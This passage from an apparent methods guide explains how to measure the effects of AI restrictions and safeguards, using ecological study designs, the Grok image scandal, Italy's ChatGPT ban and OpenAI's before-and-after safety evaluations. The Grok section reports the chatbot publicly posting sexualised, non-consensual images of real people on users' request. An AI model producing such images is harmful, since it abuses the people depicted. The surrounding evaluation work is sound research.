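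The simulation also ranked BACI above randomised trials, which passed the 30% test at least 51.3% of the time. Pescott and Stewart (2022), in *Simulation-based study design accuracy weights are not generalisable*, called this an odd conclusion and traced it to how the simulation calculated effects. For randomised trials, it used only measurements from after the disturbance, even though small randomised groups often differ at the start. The BACI calculation corrected for those differences. Pescott and Stewart thought it unlikely that ecologists who went to the trouble of running a randomised experiment would fail to collect and use a baseline. In their reply, *Innovation and forward-thinking are needed to improve traditional synthesis methods* (2022), Christie and his co-authors acknowledged that the simulation had "unfairly penalised" randomised trials. The result is still a useful warning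 for anyone planning a small randomised trial of an AI restriction without a baseline.

### Checking against randomised trials

Social scientists can measure bias without assuming that it averages zero. In a within-study comparison, they take a randomised trial and replace its control group with people who were not randomly assigned, such as pupils at schools that did not take part. If the estimated effect changes, the new comparison group introduces bias.

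Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, combined 39 such comparisons, 24 of them about academic achievement and most of the others about job training or welfare. They defined bias as the non-randomised estimate minus the randomised one, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. They treated a bias below 0.10 as tolerable. In education, 0.10 is about the difference between a pupil at the 50th percentile and one at the 54th.

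Every design they examined had a comparison group, so their results show what a baseline adds when there is already something to compare with. The designs differed in three features:

- a pretest, which is a baseline measurement of the outcome or of something close to it
- a local comparison group, drawn from the same area as the treated group, which for education usually meant the same school district
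- rich covariates, meaning background information from at least four areas, such as age, schooling, income and health

The table shows results for each study's main outcomes. The raw figures summarise the published estimates. The modelled figures come from a Bayesian analysis, which combines information across designs and allows for variation within and between studies. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the bias.

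| Features of the study | Raw mean bias | Raw spread | Modelled mean bias | Modelled spread | Modelled chance that bias is below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.31 | 26% |
| Rich covariates | 0.17 | 0.61 | −0.06 | 0.22 | 37% |
| Local group | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 38% |
| Local group and rich covariates | 0.15 | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 47% |
| Pretest | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 55% |
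| Pretest and rich covariates | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 61% |
| Pretest and local group | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 64% |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 69% |

The spread of the biases matters more than their mean to someone evaluating a single programme, because they have no other studies to offset the bias in their own. With only a local group, the modelled mean bias is 0.02, but the individual biases are often large and cancel out in the average because they run in both directions.

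In the modelled results, a missing pretest makes the spread 1.7 to 2.2 times as large, whatever other features the study has. The best design without a pretest has a 47% chance of a tolerable bias, compared with 69% for the same design with one. A pretest alone does slightly better than a local group and rich covariates combined. The pattern is this even partly because the model pulls together the estimates for designs that share features. The raw figures are more erratic. Among studies with a local group and rich covariates, the spread is 0.06 with a pretest and 0.42 without one, but the larger figure is based on seven estimates from three studies.

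The rows also contain different studies. Thirteen of the 39 comparisons tested only one of the eight designs, so a design may look worse because its studies dealt with harder problems. Zurovac and colleagues report that a later analysis of six studies that each tested all eight designs produced largely the same ranking.

Baselines may also be most useful for test scores, because pupils who do well one year usually do well the next. A baseline is probably less informative about a harm that comes in bursts, such as fraud after criminals discover a new trick. However, Zurovac and colleagues accepted substitutes for a true pretest. For example, a state mathematics test could be the baseline for scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. An evaluator who lacks earlier figures for the exact harm may therefore get much of the same benefit from a closely related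 measure.

### Bigger effects in river experiments

A third kind of study compares separate experiments that used different designs. Haristoy, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems*, gathered 1,284 effect sizes from 53 experiments in which researchers reduced the flow in streams or artificial channels. BACI designs gave effects about 2.1 times as large as before-after designs and 1.7 times as large as control-impact designs. The team concluded that weak designs had led ecologists to underestimate the harm that drought does to rivers.

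They may be right, but larger effects are not by themselves evidence of less bias. Nobody knows the true effect of the droughts in these experiments, so BACI studies could be overestimating it. The team also ignored the direction of each effect, because the expected direction is unclear for many measures. Without signs, random errors no longer cancel out. If a drought had no effect, estimates of −0.4 and +0.4 would average zero, but without their signs they average 0.4. A larger average could therefore reflect either a stronger effect or more error.

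Because these were separate experiments rather than one dataset analysed in different ways, the designs also differed in other ways. The median effective sample size was 40.9 for BACI and 2.0 for before-after. Haristoy and colleagues adjusted for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Without that adjustment, the ratio between BACI and before-after effects would have been about 1.4 instead of 2.1. They say that design and sample size overlap too closely to estimate the small-study effect separately for each design. They also acknowledge that BACI experiments may have used different facilities or scales.

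Haristoy and colleagues support their argument with the 2019 simulation, reporting that the simpler designs found the right direction of effect 70% of the time and BACI 100%. The original figures were about 75% and at least 94%, which is a smaller gap. The simulation does support their argument on one point: before-after and control-impact studies were about twice as likely to underestimate an effect as to overestimate it. But this result depends on the kinds of change in the 47 datasets behind the simulation and is not a general property of those designs.

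### Applying the figures to one AI restriction

A margin of error based on one of these bias figures can exclude the correct answer. In the invented example, the later rates of 7 and 8 put the restricted region 12.5% below the comparison region. If the only error were a bias with the standard deviation of 0.091 from the 2020 study, the 95% range for the effect would run from a 27% reduction to a 5% increase. The correct answer, calculated from the full table with its baseline, is a 34% reduction when measured as a proportion, which is outside that range.

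The starting gaps in the 2019 datasets suggest a standard deviation nearer 0.27 on the same scale. With that figure, the range runs from a reduction of almost half to an increase of almost half. It includes the correct answer but gives very little evidence about whether the restriction worked. The choice between the two figures matters more than anything in the evaluator's own data, and neither figure comes from studies of AI.

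There is no strong reason to expect AI harms to behave like fish counts or test scores. Ecologists can often find a comparison site a few kilometres away with the same weather and similar species. Two countries may differ in how many people use chatbots, what they use them for and how readily they report problems, so the gap between them before an intervention could be much larger. AI harms can also change quickly as companies update their systems and new users arrive, so before-after studies of AI restrictions are risky too. An evaluator therefore cannot use the ecological results to judge whether a missing baseline or a missing comparison group would add more error.

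Pescott and Stewart argue that analysts should examine each study's likely biases individually instead of relying on a general score for its design. They note that a study with an apparently weak design may be unbiased, and that an apparently strong one may have a flaw that is hard to see. For a restriction on AI in one region, that means asking how users there differed from those elsewhere, what else changed at the time, and why the region adopted it.

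AI companies could produce better figures, because they sometimes hold complete records for a safeguard they introduced in some places and not others. They could leave out the records from before the safeguard, calculate the control-impact estimate, and measure how far it differs from the BACI estimate. If they had introduced the safeguard at random, they could also replace the control group with users from elsewhere, as Zurovac and colleagues' studies did, and measure the bias directly. A few dozen such tests would give later evaluators a margin of error based on the kind of system they are studying.

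## Recovering a baseline from records kept for other purposes

A missing baseline makes an evaluation much less accurate, so an evaluator should first check whether one can still be recovered. Even if nobody measured the harm before a restriction began, somebody may have kept records from that time, such as chat logs, public posts or letters of complaint. The evaluator can count instances of the harm in those records now.

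Evaluators of aid programmes have dealt with missing baselines for decades. Michael Bamberger notes in the World Bank's *Reconstructing Baseline Data for Impact Evaluation and Results Measurement* (2010) that baseline studies often do not happen even when they are in the project plan and their funding has been approved. In the World Bank's *Can we trust shoestring evaluations?*, the economist Martin Ravallion doubts that more than 10% of current development projects have any baseline data collected at the time. Bamberger's note, as BetterEvaluation outlines it, covers reconstructing a baseline from other data sources, the programme's own administrative files, recollections, interviews with well-informed people and group interviews. The comparison group also needs a reconstructed baseline, and a programme's own files seldom cover that group.

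For a restriction on AI, the main candidates are these:

| Record | What it may contain | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Prompts and answers, with times and accounts | The company controls access and may delete them |
| Public posts | Dated requests and images | Deleted posts and private use are missing |
| App reviews | Complaints in users' own words | Few users write one, and there is no count of sessions |
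| Complaints to companies, police or regulators | Serious cases, often with details | Victims must know where to complain |
| Activity data from other services | Long, regular series for many countries | Rarely measures the harm itself |
| People's recollections | Events that nobody wrote down | Memory is unreliable and standards change |

Logs are the most urgent records to preserve because companies may delete them on a schedule, though a regulator can prevent this. On 8 January 2026, during a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok, the European Commission extended an order requiring the social network X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from a European non-profit. Old prompts are useful even without the answers because a company that still has the earlier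 model can run them through it again.

### Tests for an old record

To serve as a baseline, an old record should use the same definition of harm as the later one, come from an equally thorough search, cover the same population, and have been created independently of the restriction.

Definitions often become inconsistent because records tend to describe what a programme did rather than what it achieved. Woodhouse, de Lange and Milner-Gulland (2016), in *Evaluating the impacts of conservation interventions on human wellbeing*, call the direct products of a project outputs and the changes that follow from them outcomes. If a project gives households beehives, the honey is an output and the extra income is an outcome. A filter's count of blocked prompts is also an output, so an evaluator cannot compare it with an earlier count of people harmed, which is an outcome.

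The method of counting can also change the definition. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of the companion chatbot Replika, posted on Google's app store from September 2017 to October 2023. They were studying how users experienced sexual harassment by the chatbot, but six years of dated reviews could also provide a baseline for testing a safeguard. They discarded very short reviews and, to save money, those longer than 68 tokens (words or pieces of words), which removed about a third of the total. Software then selected the 35,105 with a negative tone. The language model GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as apparent complaints of harassment, and the researchers rejected 240 after reading them, leaving 800.

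The original reviews probably contained more than 800 complaints. Long reviews may contain some of the most detailed accounts, and human readers checked only the small minority of reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged. These omissions matter little if an evaluator uses the same procedure for both periods, because it should miss a similar share each time. But an evaluator who used it for the "before" count and read every review for the "after" count could find an increase that came entirely from the more careful reading.

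Changes in who writes reviews can also mislead. Replika's developer once removed the app's erotic roleplay feature, which angered some customers. If those customers posted thousands of reviews about the removal, harassment complaints would make up a smaller share of all reviews even if the chatbot harassed as many people as before.

Independence is hardest to establish for records that people compiled during an argument about the restriction. Campaigners who want a ban have reason to collect the worst cases, and a company's staff may classify incidents more leniently once they know the log will be used to judge their new safeguard. Records that someone was already keeping for an unrelated purpose are safer.

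### When counting starts with the restriction

A new restriction often brings new ways to detect harm, which can make harm appear to rise when it is falling. In the invented example, actual harm in the restricted region falls from 12 to 7 incidents per 10,000 sessions. Suppose that before the restriction users could complain only to an obscure email address, so one incident in four was recorded, a rate of 3 per 10,000. The restriction then introduces a "report" button and a team of reviewers, and three incidents in four are recorded, a rate of 5.25. Recorded harm rises by 75% while actual harm falls by 42%. Given the fall from 12 to 7, recorded harm will rise whenever the share of incidents detected grows by more than about 71%.

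A comparison group does not solve this if it lacks the button. If the other region still records one incident in four, its recorded rate falls from 2.25 to 2, and the BACI estimate is +2.5 instead of the correct −4. The estimate is wrong even though both groups have a baseline and the calculation is sound, because the restriction changed how incidents were recorded in only one group.

The evaluator could draw random samples of stored conversations from both periods and have the same people label them without knowing the dates. An automatic classifier can do the labelling if nobody updates it halfway through. Keeping the email address open and counting only the complaints that arrive there works less well, because some people who would have written an email will now press the button.

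Detection can also get worse. If a restriction pushes users from public forums into private chat groups, researchers who rely on public posts will see less harm whether or not there is less of it.

### Asking people to remember

Where no record survives, evaluators can ask people what things were like before the intervention. Ravallion tested this method on a large antipoverty programme in rural China that already had detailed before-and-after surveys of both programme and comparison villages. At the end, he also asked households how their living standards had changed since the programme began. He could then estimate the programme's effect separately from the surveys and from people's memories.

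Neither calculation found a significant long-term effect on average, but this agreement does not validate the cheaper method, because the recollections were only a weak and biased guide to how much each household's consumption had changed. Among households with the same actual change, those that started out richer tended to remember more improvement. Respondents also misjudged how long ago things had happened, an error called telescoping. Most of the programme's benefits came in the earlier half of the period, and people in the programme villages gave that half too little weight.

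Adjusting for the known differences between villages increased the error by making the programme appear more beneficial. Ravallion thought the most likely explanation was that the known and unknown differences had biased the result in opposite directions, so correcting for only the known ones left a larger error. This was one study, and he knew of no other test of the method in programme evaluation. People may remember a specific event, such as losing money to a caller with a cloned voice, more accurately than something as vague as their past living standards, especially if a bank statement confirms the date.

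Response shift is a different problem, in which the intervention changes the standard people use to judge their situation. Suppose a restriction on companion chatbots comes with a campaign about their dangers. Before the campaign, a mother would have rated the risk to her son as 3 out of 10. Afterwards, she knows more about the subject and rates the current risk as 5, but says it used to be 8. Comparing the ratings she would give at each time suggests that the risk rose by 2, while comparing her current rating with her retrospective one suggests that it fell by 3.

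The retrospective rating at least applies one standard to both dates, so some evaluators want one even when they have a genuine baseline. It still relies on memory, and people who approve of the restriction can easily express that approval through their ratings. Asking the same question in a place without the restriction helps only if the campaign reached that place too, because otherwise the standard has shifted in only one group.

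### Grok's image limits

The scandal over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much of a baseline researchers can recover from public posts. In December 2025, X users increasingly replied to other people's photographs by asking Grok to undress the person shown, and Grok posted the results publicly.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, uses 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, collected without filtering by content. A Google model labelled the images, and a manual check of 100 gave similar proportions. The report found that 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Bouchaud collected this baseline on 2 January, after the images were posted but before X introduced its main limits. It excludes any images that users or X had already deleted.

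AI Forensics measured the share again on 13 and 14 January and found it was below 10%. Several things had happened in between. The dates below come from the AI Forensics brief; *Follow-Up* (2026), a blog post by Copyleaks, which sells AI-detection software; and Desmarais's Euronews article, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | First sample: 53% of images show minimal attire |
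| 6 January | Copyleaks reports that X appears to be limiting some prompts |
| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 13 to 14 January | Second sample: under 10% |
| 14 January (15 January according to AI Forensics) | X announces technical measures to stop Grok putting real people in revealing clothing |

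The announcement came too late to have caused a fall that AI Forensics was already measuring. But the measures may have been running for several days by then, because X announced that it had already implemented them. The date a company switches a safeguard on matters more than the date it tells the public, and only X's internal records are likely to show when that happened.

The paywall of 9 January came early enough to explain the fall, but it could have lowered the share only by changing who was using Grok or how they behaved. Verified users had made 22% of the images before that date and virtually all of them afterwards. If their habits stayed the same, the share after the paywall would match the December share among verified users. For that to be 10%, the share among everyone else would have to have been about 65%, because 22% of the images at 10% and 78% at 65% average out at 53%. Such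 a difference is possible but seems unlikely. AI Forensics could check by calculating the December share for verified users alone. If it was near one half, a change in who was using Grok cannot explain the fall.

AI Forensics concludes that X had probably introduced some safeguards, and limits on prompts are the most plausible explanation. These could be the early limits that Copyleaks noticed, the measures that X later announced, or both. But the evidence is a before-after comparison on a single platform during an international scandal, and some users may have stopped making such requests because journalists and regulators were watching.

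A share also doesn't show how many images there were. Suppose Grok made 1,000 images a day in December, 530 of them showing minimal attire. If the paywall removed everyone except verified users, and they carried on as before, Grok would make 220 images a day, about 117 of them showing minimal attire. That is 78% fewer, but the share would still be 53%. If instead Grok's output rose to 5,300 images a day and the share fell to 10%, the number showing minimal attire would still be 530.

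The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, or roughly 250,000 a day. An evaluator would need a count for a later period, made the same way, to work out how many images the limits prevented.

An evaluator also cannot fill gaps in one series with figures from another. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates online abuse, collected requests to Grok for one hour on 7 January. According to CIR's *Grok'd*, 98% of the 1,168 requests about women and 66% of the 457 about men were sexualised, or 89% overall. This figure is not comparable with the two from AI Forensics, because CIR counted requests rather than finished images, used a different definition, and searched by keyword, which tends to find abusive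 requests and miss harmless ones. CIR warns that the keyword search introduced selection bias. Placing its figure between the other two would make the problem appear to have grown by two thirds in a week and then almost disappeared.

The AI Forensics figures also cover only the images that Grok posted on X. Grok's own website and app offered far more explicit material, including full nudity, and CIR found that the website did not even require a login. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Such images were therefore still available, but without a matching figure for December, we can't tell whether users had moved there from X. Grok refused when Desmarais's newsroom asked it for a sexual image on 20 January, but one refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to other wordings.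 Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem persisted.

### Adding a comparison group from public posts

Public posts can sometimes provide a comparison group as well as a baseline. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines what happened after the sexual deepfake website MrDeepfakes closed and the US House of Representatives voted in April 2025 for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against non-consensual intimate images. One outcome it measures is the number of posts in "Adult Requests", a section of the message board 4chan where many users ask others to make such deepfakes. It compares this number with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unaffected forums chosen to track the affected one as closely as possible before these events.

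After the intervention, the section received on average about 3,294 more posts than its synthetic control, and the researchers conclude that the closure and the vote caused an increase. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Their test compared the section with others and ranked it first of ten, which gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with a ranking of ten. An incident also took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and it came back only three days before the vote, so some of the later posts may have come from users catching up. The researchers also labelled posts without looking at the images, so they may have misjudged some requests. Even so, the study measures something close to the harm, with data from before the intervention and a comparison group, collected without help from any of the platforms.

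### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Three papers use the episode to study the productivity of software developers. They measure a downside of the ban, but none of them examines whether it had the safety benefit of protecting anyone's privacy.

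Their method is still a good model for reconstructing a baseline. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, automatically records the time and type of every action in public projects. This archive existed before the ban, covers other countries, and counted actions the same way before and after the ban began. The researchers could therefore build a full BACI comparison afterwards, using the locations developers gave in their profiles.

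Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first results, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within three weeks of the ban. They replaced that paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed developers for 16 weeks in *Beyond Code* (2025).

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
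|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 before matching |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before and two after | Four working days before and four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main outcome | Whether a developer released software that day | Whether a developer did any productive work that day | Number of projects started, code changes and proposed changes each week |
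| Overall result | Down about 50%, but only for developers who listed an organisation | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Experience | Fall mainly among accounts opened before 2016 and those with few followers | Less experienced developers up about 8% | Newest quarter of accounts down 15.2% |

The 50% figure is the least reliable. Releases occur on only about 2.4% of developer-days, so the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. The 2023 paper tested four outcomes in two groups of developers, and this was the only one of the eight results to reach statistical significance. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one such result. The outcomes overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, but still high enough for caution. The fall also disappeared over the next three working days.

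Bonabi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2024 paper mainly to its short study period. They argue that software projects develop over weeks, so four days is too short to see the effect of losing a tool. But their own weekly estimates do not fit this explanation well, because the largest drop came in almost the same days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Output was 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban, 2.9% lower in the second and 0.7% lower in the third, before falling again in the fourth.

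The choice of outcome probably matters more. A developer who makes eight code changes in a day instead of ten is less productive by Bonabi and colleagues' measure, but equally active by Kreitmeir and Raschky's in the 2024 paper. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also repeated their analysis with the number of actions and report broadly the same pattern, so the choice of outcome may not be the whole explanation either.

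The overall results are also closer than they look. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a 4% fall to about a 9% rise for the 2024 estimate, and from about a 10% fall to about a 2% fall for Bonabi and colleagues. If both outcomes respond to the ban in the same way, a fall of around 3% is consistent with both papers.

The pattern of activity before the ban is also consistent with a smaller effect. Relative to developers in the comparison countries, Italian developers were about 6% more active in early February than in the last week of March. None of the weekly differences before the ban is statistically significant, which Bonabi and colleagues take as support for parallel trends. But by a rough calculation from their weekly figures, the estimated fall would shrink from 6.4% to about 4% if the baseline were only the last four weeks before the ban. Italian output returned to about its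 earlier level once the ban ended, which suggests that the ban did have some effect.

The opposite results for inexperienced developers are harder to reconcile. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners lose time to ChatGPT code they cannot recognise as faulty, or that ChatGPT distracts them. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that beginners depend on it. The groups also differ, since the 2024 paper's less experienced developers make up about half of its sample. The increase in that paper peaked two days after the ban and then shrank, so beginners could have gained briefly and lost over the month, though neither paper tests this directly.

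The ban began just before Easter, when Italians might slow down more or less than their neighbours. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, as if a ban had begun then, and found no comparable effect. An evaluator with only a few weeks of earlier records could not have run this check.

### How Italians got round the ban

People in Italy could get around the block on ChatGPT with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user in Milan appear to be in Paris. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reconstructed a baseline for circumvention from Google searches and the public statistics of Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. They compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other European Union countries.

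On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of interest in VPNs was 52.2 percentage points higher in Italy than in the synthetic control, and over the week it averaged 20.6 points higher. The index measures searches rather than use, and some people may have searched because VPNs were in the news. The Tor data come closer to actual behaviour. Use of Tor bridges (unlisted entry points that are harder to block) rose by roughly a tenth over the week, while use of ordinary entry points hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, so nobody can calculate from their results what share of Italian users evaded the ban.

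Like contamination in a trial, circumvention would shrink the ban's measured effect on productivity. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out a large distortion by looking only at the first week, and found similar results. They assumed few people had started using VPNs by then, but the searches rose most on the first working day, which makes that assumption doubtful. Many employers forbid VPNs on office computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so developers may have found it easier to evade the ban at home.

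Developers could also have switched to another AI system, but the papers disagree about what was available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues date both chatbots' European releases to after the ban, in July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, was certainly available. If many developers had switched to it, the ban should have done less damage in the programming languages Copilot supported. Bonabi and colleagues did find a smaller fall in those languages, 5.2% compared with 8.5% in others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

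A developer who reached ChatGPT through a VPN could go on giving it personal data, so the ban protected the privacy of fewer people than it formally covered. OpenAI's logs might show how much Italian use fell, but they would record many of the people who evaded the ban as users in France or Germany. An evaluator who counted only Italian sessions would mistake some of the evasion for compliance.

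## Re-running an AI system without the safeguard

Old records contain only what someone happened to keep, but evaluators of AI safeguards may also be able to measure the baseline later. A developer who has kept an earlier model, or who can switch off a filter, can give the system a set of prompts without the safeguard and see how it answers, even months after the safeguard went live. Ecologists can't re-run the same stretch of coast without the power station.

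The versions with and without the safeguard receive the same prompts, so a change in the users or in the news cannot explain a difference between their answers. The evaluator can therefore observe something close to the counterfactual for the system's answers, though not for other outcomes, instead of estimating it from another region or an earlier year.

### Running the comparison

The evaluator first defines what counts as a harmful answer and draws a sample of prompts, without looking at how either version responds. The evaluator then runs each prompt with and without the safeguard, keeping the developer's standing instructions, the tools and the settings the same. Graders judge the answers in random order without knowing which version produced them. Blinding is rarely perfect, because a filter often replaces the answer with a stock refusal that graders soon recognise.

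Suppose an evaluator does this with 1,000 prompts and gets these invented results:

| | Harmful with safeguard | Harmless with safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful without safeguard | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| Harmless without safeguard | 15 | 865 | 880 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The harmful share falls from 12% to 7%. All of that difference comes from the 80 discordant pairs, the prompts for which only one version gave a harmful answer. If the safeguard had no effect, these pairs should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 65 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

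To get a confidence interval, call the 65 improved pairs *b*, the 15 worsened pairs *c* and the number of prompts *n*:

difference = (c − b) / n = −0.050

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √77.5 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0088

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the safeguard lowered the harmful share by between 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to between 2.4 and 7.6 points. Pairing narrows the interval because the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. Both produced harm on 55 prompts, whereas about eight would be expected if their failures were unrelated.

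The 15 worsened pairs do not prove that the safeguard did damage, because language models usually vary their answers from one run to the next. The evaluator should also run the unsafeguarded version twice and count how often its two answers to the same prompt get different grades. Averaging the grades of ten answers per prompt reduces this noise, but counting those answers as 10,000 separate prompts would be pseudoreplication.

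Grading errors can shrink the estimate even when they affect both versions equally. If graders miss a fifth of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones, a true fall of 5 percentage points in harmful answers is measured as 3.9. Grading errors can also create an apparent change where there was none. When GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on a test of hateful content, OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate disallowed text, and its policies allow such translations.

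The sample also needs some ordinary, harmless prompts. Otherwise a safeguard that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Choosing the version to compare with

"Without the safeguard" can describe several different systems. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ask developers to test both a pre-mitigation model, which refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation model, which has its safeguards in place. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so a pre-mitigation model may never have existed. In that case, they would have to build a "helpful-only" version for the test.

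If a company added a filter in October to a model that already refused many requests, the filter should be compared with the September system, including its older safeguards. Using a helpful-only model as the baseline would credit the new filter with refusals that the older safeguards were already producing. A helpful-only model is, however, a good guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

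Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' disclosures and found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards, used inconsistent methods and often published results too vague to inform policy. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without defining how often it refused, and published no matching results for the finished product. Some of Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused requests. OpenAI's report on its o1 model did compare both versions. Outside evaluators mostly tested finished products, possibly because they could not get access to other versions.

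Bowen and colleagues had the same problem, so their case study does not use the comparison they recommend. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused, to estimate the knowledge of four released models. They then rewrote the questions as open-ended requests and kept 39 that a classifier judged unsafe.

| Model | Correct multiple-choice answers | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
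|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

With 39 requests, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 50% is about 16 points either way. The two columns also measure different things, knowledge and willingness, so the difference between them isn't the effect of a safeguard. Measuring that effect would require each model's compliance rate with its safeguards removed.

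Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that testing a model's ability is enough, because its refusals hardly matter if it cannot help with a chemical weapon even when it tries. They reply that testing the refusals shows whether the same safeguards might hold on a more capable model later. Their reply is reasonable, but it also means that a safeguard can greatly reduce compliance without having prevented any harm so far.

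### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety report, compares the new version with the one from 15 August. Two of the tests, on emotional reliance and on signs of psychosis or mania, did not exist in August. OpenAI later ran the August version through them, which gave it a baseline.

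OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) adds two other kinds of evidence. The table shows all three kinds as reductions in the share of undesired answers. The reductions in the first column are calculated from the published scores, which are in brackets.

| Subject of conversation | Hard cases graded by software, August to October | Hard cases graded by clinicians, GPT-4o to new GPT-5 | Estimate for real traffic |
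|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 89% (27% acceptable to 92%) | 39% (677 answers) | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% (77% to 91%) | 52% (630 answers) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (50% to 97%) | 42% (507 answers) | 80% |

Each of the software-graded tests used more than 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI picked because they were likely to produce bad answers. It built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, so the conversations were not ordinary traffic.

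Choosing prompts this way can make a new version look better when it isn't. If two equally good versions each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with 40 failures in common, the old version will score 0% and the new one 60% on a test built from the old version's failures. Choosing prompts by what the user wrote, rather than by how the old version answered, would avoid this. OpenAI does not report enough to show how much of the rise from 27% to 92% came from the selection. The estimated fall in real traffic suggests that the new version did improve, though perhaps by less.

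OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model what a good answer looks like and to score its answers. A high score therefore shows that the model learned the guides, but not whether the guides describe what helps someone in a crisis.

The clinicians provide a partial check on the software, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the August version. They found smaller falls, possibly because they were stricter or because GPT-4o had been better than the August model. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of answers, whereas two people choosing at random between two ratings would agree on half. OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model wrote each answer, and publishes no discordant pairs or confidence intervals. With samples this large, chance could not produce the biggest changes, but it might well explain smaller ones, such as the drop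 in the extremism score from 0.933 to 0.925.

The traffic estimates cover real use, but they come from comparing different conversations before and after the change. During the same period, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI attributes the improvement on self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards together.

None of these comparisons isolates a single safeguard, because the versions differ by at least a whole model update. When OpenAI introduced a training method called safe-completions with GPT-5, it reported both comparisons with its older o3 model and controlled experiments on the method. Only the experiments could separate the method's effect from the effects of other changes between the models.

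A newer example comes closer to comparing a system with and without a single safeguard. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. With these and related updates, safe responses in test cases designed to be high-risk improved by 39% for self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. It also compared everyday chats with and without the notes, the kind of check for side effects that a safeguard needs, and found no meaningful user preference.

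### Replaying ordinary conversations

A developer can avoid the bias of testing only hard cases by replaying a random sample of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut each conversation just after a user's message, removed the original reply and had a different model write a new one. They used this procedure to forecast how new models would behave after release, but it also works for comparing one model with a safeguard on and off.

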